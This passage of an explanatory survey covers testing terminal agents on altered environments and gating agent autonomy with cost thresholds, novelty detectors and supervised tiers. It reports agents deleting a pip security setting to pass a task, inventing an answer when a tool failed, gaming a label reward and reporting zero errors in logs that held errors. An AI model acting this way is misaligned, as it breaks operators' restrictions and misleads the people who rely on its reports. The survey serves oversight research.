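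These values are easier to measure than traffic conditions, because a script can read most of them directly from the server, while a car needs a sensor to recognise fog. The company could compare its servers with the agent's test containers in an afternoon, and could build a container for nearly any missing pair.

The requests are harder to describe because employees write them in ordinary language. Any set of values for "what the user wants" will group together requests that need different actions. A language model could sort the requests into kinds, as SCOUT's teacher does for traffic scenes, but its mistakes would distort the measured coverage.

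A list like this also describes the server at one moment, but the agent changes the server as it works. The agent may start a task with read-only access and obtain wider permissions halfway through. The order of commands also matters. Making a backup and then deleting the original is safe, but deleting the original first leaves nothing to back up. Kuhn lists tests that cover sequences of events as a possible extension for autonomous systems, but even 20 kinds of command produce 8,000 sequences of three.

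## Changing a known environment and measuring the loss

To find out which untested conditions would make an agent fail, a company can create them one at a time in a test container, give the agent a task it already does well, and compare its success rates with and without each condition. The task and its grading stay the same, so the difference measures the condition's effect.

Comparing scores on different tasks can be misleading. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one set of tools and tested them on tasks that needed others. On a benchmark called FTRL, one small model scored 34.8 out of 100 on tasks with familiar tools and 60.4 on tasks with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tools are unlikely to help an agent, so the tasks with unfamiliar tools were probably easier.

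### Breaking one assumption

An agent relies on many things that its instructions never promise, for example that a folder is writable or that a command behaves as usual. A random change to a container may not affect any of them, or may make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore start from runs that succeeded. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), produced the UTF-16 log task described earlier. It uses GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model:

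1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. The model reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them, with evidence from the commands.
3. It proposes changes that would each break an assumption, and AGNI discards duplicates and changes that would be hard to build or would hardly affect the agent.
4. The model edits the container and writes an adapted solution. The instruction and the success criterion stay the same.
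5. AGNI runs both solutions. The adapted one must pass and the original one must fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once. AGNI rejects the change if a successful run shows no sign of adapting, or if any run tries to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small model and register it on the server. In successful runs, the agent started the server with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. AGNI added a script, also named nohup, that will not launch the server, although the server still starts without nohup. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the launch log, found the obstacle and started the server directly. In another, it kept using nohup and never got the server running.

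Singh and colleagues built test sets that pair original tasks with changed versions, with 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how plausible each change would be in real use, and 72% of the changes got a 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The adaptation gap and the recovery fraction

The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones:

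$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

GPT-5.5 completed 97.0% of the original Endless Terminals tasks and 74.5% of the changed ones, so its gap is 22.5 percentage points.

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with an instruction that disclosed the exact change but not how to deal with it. The recovery fraction is the share of the loss that this disclosure wins back:

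$$\rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

Suppose disclosure raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 74.5% to 90%. Disclosure would then recover 15.5 of the 22.5 points lost, a fraction of 0.69. The other 7 points would be lost to changes the agent can't handle even when it knows about them.

A small gap can mean that the agent had few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, a gap of about 14 points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9% to 46.6%, a gap about twice as large. But Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

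### Seven models on the changed tasks

Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
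| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The models' ranking also changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points behind it on the changed ones. The same reversal occurred on Terminal-Bench 2.

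The way AGNI selects changes affects some of these comparisons. It drops any change on which GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts, which gives GPT-5.5 an advantage over the other models. Singh and colleagues also used results from GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model to balance the test sets between changes with small and large effects, which may have exaggerated GPT-5.4-mini's loss. The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 on Endless Terminals is more convincing, because the task selection didn't use either model's results.

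AGNI derives its changes from GPT-5.5's runs, so other models might have solved the tasks without using the changed component. But between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs used it, depending on the model and test set.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, where it succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

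### Noticing a change and dealing with it

Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the loss on average on Endless Terminals, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Despite this recovery, the records of the agents' runs show that failing to notice changes is not their main problem.

GPT-5.5 read each run on the changed tasks and marked how far the agent had got through three steps. An agent recognises a change when it treats the evidence as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to fix the problem, and revises its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

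| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 often failed to work out what had changed. A separate detector of changed dynamics would help it little in those runs if the alarm didn't identify the cause. (GPT-5.5 was judging its own runs as well as Grok-4.20's, which may have favoured it.)

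Weaker agents also retried failed approaches more often. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 succeeded in 64% of the runs in which it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy, but in only 20% of those in which it revised without a diagnosis. Some of that difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

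In about a fifth of its runs, GPT-5.5 never recognised the change. Some changes stay hidden unless the agent checks its work. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and AGNI had added a setting that pointed the service to a missing database file. The program still compiled, but the service couldn't start. In one run, GPT-5.5 stopped after confirming that the finished file existed. In another, it launched the service, read the error and fixed the problem. GPT-5.5 also reported zero errors in the UTF-16 logs, while the weaker GPT-5.4-mini found the encoding.

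### When the agent should not adapt

AGNI's tests don't show whether the agent was allowed to remove an obstacle. In one task, the agent has to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. AGNI added a line to the machine's settings that stops pip from searching the public package index. GPT-OSS-120B found the line, deleted it and passed the test.

A company may have added such a line to keep unreviewed packages off its servers. In that case, an agent that deletes it has broken a security rule and should have stopped to ask. Singh and colleagues' example of adaptation has the same problem, because they count restoring write access as a valid solution when a folder the agent needs has become read-only.

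The AGNI paper acknowledges that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by violating operational constraints, and it suggests future tests of whether agents respect access boundaries. Until such tests exist, a high success rate on changed tasks may come partly from agents working around restrictions. A company that uses AGNI should read the successful runs and count those in which the agent changed a permission or security setting without approval.

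### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals. One had only original tasks, another had 4,000 original tasks and changed versions of 4,000 different ones, and a third had both the original and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks. The success rates below are for test tasks that were not in the training data.

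| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Original and changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Both versions, and the agent labels the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary training raised the model's success rates on both the original and the changed tasks but widened the gap between them. Training on both versions of the same tasks quadrupled the success rate on changed tasks, but the gap was still slightly larger than before any training. A company needs to look at both success rates, because the gap alone would show no improvement.

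The labels in the last row are "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" and "verify". They seem to help because the agent has to consider what each command is for. Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One method rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after it labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The agent then followed 88.2% of failures with such a step within two commands, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The agent had learned to produce the rewarded sequence without getting better at the tasks.

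The benefit of training on changed tasks carried over only weakly to tasks from another source. On the changed TB-Lite tasks, the success rate rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with training on both the original and changed versions of each task.

### Four kinds of shift

AGNI looks for a suitable change to each task. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead chose the kinds of change in advance and applied them to a whole set of tasks. In their test environment, OpenAgent, an agent answers questions about places in Beijing with a set of 12 tools, such as one that finds a phone number from a location. The names and phone numbers are random, so the agent can't answer from memory.

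Lv and colleagues distinguish shifts in the query, the available actions, the observations, and the whole domain. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate successful runs, while reinforcement learning rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of the fully trained agents. Where Lv and colleagues ran a test three times, changing a different tool each time, the figure is the average.

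| Shift | What changed | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Query | Irrelevant details surround the request | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Action | A tool has a random name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Action | Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Observation | A tool returns an error that names its replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Observation | A tool returns nothing | 55.2% | 62.5% |
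| Domain | Medical facilities replace places in the city | 59.2% | 87.8% |

The supervised agent often ignored feedback. When an error message named a replacement tool, it sometimes continued as though the first call had worked. Lv and colleagues suggest this happened because every call in its training examples had succeeded, so it had never had to react to a failure. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually switched tools.

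But irrelevant details in the request lowered the reinforcement learning agent's score by 30 percentage points and the supervised agent's by only 7. Both did badly when the order in which the tools depended on each other was reversed, even though the documentation gave the new order. An agent's result on one kind of shift is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, and an overall robustness score would depend on which shifts the testers included.

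The size of a loss also depends on how many tasks use the changed part. Distance questions make up about 28% of the OpenAgent data. When the distance tool returned nothing, the supervised agent's overall accuracy fell by 24.5 points, so it probably failed nearly all of those questions. If only 5% of the questions had been about distance, the same weakness would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points. AGNI largely avoids this problem because it changes a component that nearly every run uses.

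OpenAgent also includes impossible tasks, which AGNI filters out. In one test, a necessary tool fails and has no alternative, so the agent should say that it can't answer. The supervised agent did so in 0.2% of cases. The other agent often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. In one run, it assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Its training had rewarded correct answers to solvable questions and had never rewarded a refusal.

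Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the supervised agent's training examples, adding unexpected feedback, renamed tools and impossible tasks. The agent's refusal rate on impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. When the altered examples contained only unexpected feedback or only renamed tools, the rate was about 2%. The agent refused reliably only after practising refusals in training, which suggests that training on constructed changes helps mainly with similar changes.

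To check that their results didn't depend on artificial tools, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained the agents. The main patterns were the same. But results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence about the much stronger models that companies use as agents in late 2026.

### Small variations and consistency

Rewording test questions can be enough to lower a model's score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. According to the paper, this is evidence that the models had partly learned the original wording.

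Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout.

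The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Having several chances to fail could explain most of this fall, so it doesn't show that the variations are harder than the originals. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with a probability of 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. For accuracies of 96% and 98%, the figures are 85% and 92%, and the measured average lies within that range.

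A terminal agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from errors will complete a forty-step task only about 30% of the time, even if the environment doesn't change. A company that measures an adaptation gap should therefore also run the original task several times, or it may mistake ordinary unreliability for an effect of the change.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The results are therefore more worrying for an agent that works from screenshots than for one that reads command output.

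### From a constructed change to a real server

An adaptation gap measures how sensitive an agent is to changes that someone has thought of and built, not how far a particular deployment environment is from the tests. GPT-5.5's gap is 22.5 points whether a company's servers are almost identical to the test containers or completely different.

To predict the agent's success on its servers, the company also needs to know what share of its tasks involves such a change. If 10% do, and the changes are as hard as AGNI's, GPT-5.5's success rate would fall from 97.0% to about 94.8%. If 60% do, it would fall to 83.5%. AGNI measures the size of the loss but not that share, and the plausibility ratings don't measure it either, since a realistic change may occur on only one server in a thousand. Without that share, the gap is a poor basis for setting the agent's autonomy.

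The first half of AGNI could help to estimate it. The company could collect the assumptions behind the agent's successful test runs and check each one on its own servers with a read-only script. If 50 tasks rely on 200 assumptions, and 12 of these are false on the servers and affect nine tasks, the share of affected tasks is 18%. The company could then reproduce those 12 conditions in a test container and measure the loss from each, which would be more informative than an average over changes that its servers don't have. The share would be wrong if the 50 tasks didn't resemble the agent's real work.

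Real servers also differ from the tests in many ways at once. AGNI breaks one assumption at a time, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't show that agents adapt reliably to several changes, in very long tasks or in open-ended deployment. An agent that can handle a missing tool or a read-only folder may fail when it meets both, for instance because its substitute for the tool writes to that folder.

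A robotaxi company can use the same approach in a simulator. It can replay a drive from the old city, add a tram stop in the middle of the street, and check whether the car still completes the route safely. The measured loss will be too small if the simulation leaves out something common in the new city, such as passengers who run across the road to catch a departing tram.

A terminal agent's grader can also miss a loss. AGNI keeps a change only if it makes the original solution fail the task's checks. If the change adds a synchronisation service that copies deletions to forty laptops, the original command still deletes the temporary folder and passes, so AGNI would reject the change as harmless.

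## Turning a novelty score into a level of autonomy

To act on any of these measurements, a company needs a gate, which is a rule that uses the measurement to grant, lower or withhold autonomy. The simplest gate compares the cost of human review with the expected cost of a mistake. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this gate for an agent that either carries out its own decision or passes the decision to a person.

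Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c_\ell$ the cost of a review. Acting alone costs $p\,c_w$ on average, and a review costs $c_\ell$ whatever the agent would have done. The agent should therefore act alone if

$$p < \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a failure costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 0.5%, so the agent has to be at least 99.5% sure.

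DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and that any constant bias in them raises it. For example, an agent that understates its failure probability by one percentage point would rate a 1.4% risk as 0.4% and go ahead, incurring an expected loss of 14 to avoid a review that costs 5.

The rule assumes that a review always prevents the failure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. If the stronger model is right with probability $q$, and the agent's own computing costs are negligible, the agent should act alone when $p < (1-q) + c_\ell/c_w$. When $q = 0.99$, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

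Shaikh's agent can also wait for more evidence before it decides, because only its final answer can do harm. A terminal agent can do harm partway through a task, so a company has to apply the rule before each consequential command.

### From an alarm to a failure probability

A novelty detector estimates whether an episode is new, but the cost rule requires the probability of failure. Suppose 1% of 10,000 episodes are new, and a detector flags 95% of the new episodes and 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 590 alarms, 95 for new episodes and 495 for familiar ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

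Whether those alarms are worth reviewing depends on how often the agent fails in each kind of episode. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the agent fails as often in new episodes the detector catches as in those it misses.

| Failure rate, new episodes | Failure rate, familiar episodes | Failure rate after an alarm | Failure rate without an alarm | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
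| 20% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.11% | Review the alarms |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.41% | 0.10% | Review nothing |
| 20% | 1% | 4.1% | 1.0% | Review everything |

The detector and the share of new episodes are the same in every row. To choose between the policies, the company needs to know the two failure rates, but it can't measure the agent's failure rate in new conditions until the agent has worked in them. A novelty score is therefore only one input to the gate. Others include the type of command, the agent's permissions and its record on similar tasks.

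The agent's own confidence is another possible input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest had cancelled a hotel booking, and then to either act on the prediction or escalate it. They told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

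They then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations. The estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual average accuracy of 78%, but its individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Fine-tuning fixed part of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected cost step by step, and it then made the right choice in almost every test, including on a dataset held out of training. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and only about 84% of its choices were right. A model can learn the arithmetic of the cost rule quite easily, but nobody has the accuracy figure for a new server.

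### Learning a level for each action

A company could also let the agent learn from its supervisors which actions it may do alone. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed a system that chooses each action together with one of four levels, a different scale from the five levels of Feng and colleagues:

- Level 0: a person performs the action.
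- Level 1: the agent asks for approval first.
- Level 2: the agent acts while a person watches and can override it.
- Level 3: the agent acts unsupervised.

An "autonomy profile" lists the levels the agent may use for each action in each state. A "feedback profile" estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override. The agent then plans the most efficient way to reach its goal, counting the person's effort against each plan.

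The highest level of autonomy that a person would allow doesn't always take the least of their time. Suppose an approval takes five minutes, while supervision takes two minutes plus another 20 whenever the person has to override. Supervision averages three minutes if the person overrides 5% of the time, but eight minutes if they override 30% of the time, in which case the agent should ask first.

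The agent can't raise its own limits. In what Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, it may propose trying an adjacent level of autonomy, and is more likely to propose one that looks efficient, but a person has to agree before it tries that level.

Basich and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually settles on the cheapest level for every action in every state, whatever its initial estimates of the feedback. The proof has four main conditions:

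- The person nearly always answers the same question in the same way.
- The pattern of answers doesn't change over time.
- The agent keeps meeting every combination of state and action.
- A series of steps between levels leads from the starting level to the cheapest one, and the person is willing to allow each of them.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of failures along the way. The result also depends on the supervisor's beliefs, since a supervisor who underrates the agent will keep its autonomy too low.

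In a simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with road crossings and doors. At first it had to get a person's approval or hand over control at every obstacle. When it repeated one delivery, its requests for approval fell from 45.8% of actions to none by episode 100. By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it performed 87.5% of actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. With a random start and destination each time, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback and was close to the optimal level of autonomy everywhere by episode 450.

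Basich and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Because mistakes in that lane are dangerous, they limited how far the car could generalise. If a person let it edge out while an oncoming car was far away, that approval didn't count as evidence for any other distance.

Learning can stall if the person's answers depend on something that the agent's model leaves out. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that judges a crossing only by the number of nearby vehicles, while its supervisor also considers visibility. The supervisor's answers then look random to the robot, which keeps asking for help. The paper proposes finding states where the feedback is unpredictable and adding to the agent's model the feature that best explains it. For example, engineers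 might approve half of a terminal agent's requests to delete a folder. Once the agent's model includes whether the folder has a backup, the agent may find that they approve every deletion with a backup and refuse every one without. This works only if the agent can already observe whether a backup exists.

Competence-aware systems don't use a novelty score, but a company could add one. After a move to new servers, the feedback profile still describes the old ones, so the agent should return to a low level of autonomy. Comparing the two environments could show which actions the differences affect, so that the agent has to return to low autonomy only for those actions.

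### Asking when no known answer is close

An agent on a company's servers may never meet the same state twice, so it has to reuse answers from similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is safe. In the paper, an agent can ask a mentor what to do to avoid a catastrophe, meaning any error that nobody can repair. Small risks of catastrophe add up over many steps. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance for 10,000.

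Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without further assumptions, an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case if its rate of requests to its mentor falls towards zero. This holds even if the mentor would never cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, where an answer about one region gives no information about the others. The agent has no answers for most regions, so it has to guess, and the risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

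To get a positive result, they assume "local generalisation":

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in that state. If the agent in state $s$ reuses the mentor's action from state $s'$, the risk of catastrophe changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two states. With $L = 0.02$ and a distance of 0.1, the agent adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

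Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to agents that also have to earn rewards. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If this state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
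4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning.

Similar cases support the agent's proposed action only if the mentor chose the same action in them. If the agent proposes to delete some logs but the mentor answered "archive" in every similar case, those cases don't support the deletion, so the agent asks.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step, relative to the mentor's, and its rate of requests for help both fall towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is less useful if the mentor performs poorly.

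The rate of requests can fall extremely slowly. The bound on the number of requests in $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 10,000 steps is 1,000 requests with one dimension, about 6,600 with ten and about 9,550 with a hundred. This is a worst-case bound for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that initial data would improve it considerably. But language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of features, so a company can't rely on the bound to ensure that requests will become rare.

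They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. For instance, commands to delete an ordinary folder and to delete a link to live files may differ by one word. Local generalisation holds only if the agent's measure of distance puts them far apart.

### Conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues used a different guarantee in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), an early design for robots that plan with a language model. The model gives each possible action a probability, and a method called conformal prediction determines which actions to keep. The robot acts if exactly one action remains and otherwise asks a person.

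The threshold comes from tasks with known answers. For each task, developers calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action. Suppose they have 99 tasks and want to keep the correct action 90% of the time. They take the 90th smallest of these scores, say 0.7, and keep every action with a probability of at least 0.3. If a terminal agent gives "delete" 0.48, "archive" 0.42 and "compress" 0.10 for a request to clean up logs, two actions remain, so it asks which one to take. If it gives "delete" 0.85 and divides the rest between the others, only "delete" remains, so it deletes the logs without asking.

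The method's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because the threshold corrects for the errors. But the calibration tasks and the new ones must be interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together. If every calibration task came from a company that deletes old logs, the guarantee doesn't hold at a company that archives them.

The guarantee is also an average over all tasks, whereas the cost rule applies to the tasks that the agent does alone. Suppose the target is 99.5% and the agent asks about 90% of tasks. The permitted errors, on 0.5% of all tasks, could all fall among the other 10%, which would then have a failure rate of 5%, ten times the limit in the cost rule.

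### Releasing an agent in tiers

Some proposals from 2025 and 2026, such as Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates, tie a language-model agent's autonomy to the conditions in which it has been tested. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends "release gating", in which the intended use determines what evaluators measure before release. Evaluators count constraints violated along the way as well as successful outcomes. None of the seven earlier surveys in the paper's comparison covers release gating, which suggests that the idea is new for such agents.

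A company could define a tested envelope, the set of conditions in which the agent has done well, and raise the agent's permissions in tiers. The cost rule determines how much evidence each tier needs. If a review costs 5, the threshold probability of failure for each tier is 5 divided by the cost of a failure in that tier. By the $3/n$ rule, the company needs about 3 divided by that threshold in trials, all without a failure.

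| What the agent may do alone | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files that have a tested backup | 50 | 10% | 30 |
| Restart a service | 250 | 2% | 150 |
| Delete live data | 1,000 | 0.5% | 600 |

The 600 reviews for the last tier cost 3,000, as much as three failures. If the agent later meets a condition outside the envelope, such as a link between folders, it drops to a lower tier. A script can check for many such conditions directly, so the novelty detector is left to detect those that nobody listed.

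In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose adding a second layer after the detector, which shows a person how the agent reached its output so that the person can decide whether to intervene. They argue that an alarm alone doesn't reveal the consequences of a new input, because the agent may have adapted to it successfully. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also leaves out failures of software interfaces and other infrastructure, many of which a terminal agent is likely to meet on an unfamiliar server.

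### Novelty detectors against random requests

Experiments comparing novelty-based requests for help with much simpler rules have had discouraging results. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. At any step, the agent could ask for help from a second agent that had learned the test version.

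Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for when the agent should ask for help, all based on its uncertainty about its next action. All five improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. They also tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw image. But asking at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the uncertainty rules and did about as well as the novelty detector. Random requests probably helped because many came before the agent had made its mistake.

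Trinh and colleagues also trained a rule on the test version itself, using the raw image, and it did far better than all the others. With this rule, the agent asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. With another rule, trained in the same way on the agent's internal features, the agent asked more often when the coin was absent. Training had tied asking to ledges, where the coin often lay. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since it had only needed to run right. Its features therefore had the same kind of gap as those of the classifier that had never learned to tell dogs from cats.

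*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent decides at each step whether to act or let an expert take over, and can later take control back. The paper compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert controls, and is averaged over a range of penalties.

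No method came first in more than three environments. Random requests, with the best probability chosen in advance, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. When Danesh and colleagues trained a decision rule directly on the test environments, it did substantially better in 10 of them, so the other methods still missed most of the available benefit.

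These results are weaker evidence against novelty detection in general, because both studies tested only one novelty detector. They also measured average scores, which favours random requests. If a terminal agent asks about a random 10% of its commands, it has a 90% chance of running the one that deletes the database without asking. Still, a company should check that a novelty detector beats random requests at the same rate before using it as a gate.

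### Calibrating a gate without the new environment

The main objection to all of these gates is that their thresholds have to be calibrated in new environments, where data are missing. More data from familiar environments don't solve this. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities, which halves when the number of labelled runs quadruples. But if a given score corresponds to a 1% failure rate in the test containers and 10% on the company's servers, more runs in the containers only make the 1% estimate more precise.

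One reply is to treat some known environments as new. A company with agents on ten sets of servers can calibrate the gate on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each set has been held out once. The number of environments then matters more than the number of episodes. If the gate works on all ten, the company can be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 26% of similar environments, even if each test included thousands of episodes.

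Danesh and colleagues used only the familiar environment to simulate a new one. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a few tasks, then ran it on the full range of training tasks with the original agent acting as the expert. They used the threshold that worked best in this simulation. In most of the 19 environments, choosing the threshold in the real test environment would have improved the results very little.

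This is the best evidence that a company can set a threshold in advance, but it has two weaknesses. To make the copy weak enough, Danesh and colleagues had to know how well the original agent performed in the new environment, which is much of what the company wants to find out. They also left out environments where they couldn't make the copy suitably weak, and report that the method did badly in many of those.

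A company can also increase the agent's autonomy gradually and collect the missing data under supervision, as in gated exploration and tiered release. This works for frequent tasks, where reviewing 50 episodes a day yields 600 episodes in 12 days. It is impractical for a job that runs once a month, which would take 50 years to produce as many.

For rare and dangerous actions, limiting the damage is more practical. If a tested backup reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from 1,000 to 50, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 10%. The company no longer needs to know whether the failure rate is 1% or 5%, because the agent may act alone in either case. Qi and colleagues list several such measures, including the narrowest possible permissions and ways to roll back an action.

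However, whether an action is reversible also depends on the environment. A backup of the server may not restore the synchronised copies on forty laptops, and it does not reduce the damage from a failure if the agent has permission to delete it, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Tired reviewers and agents that keep asking

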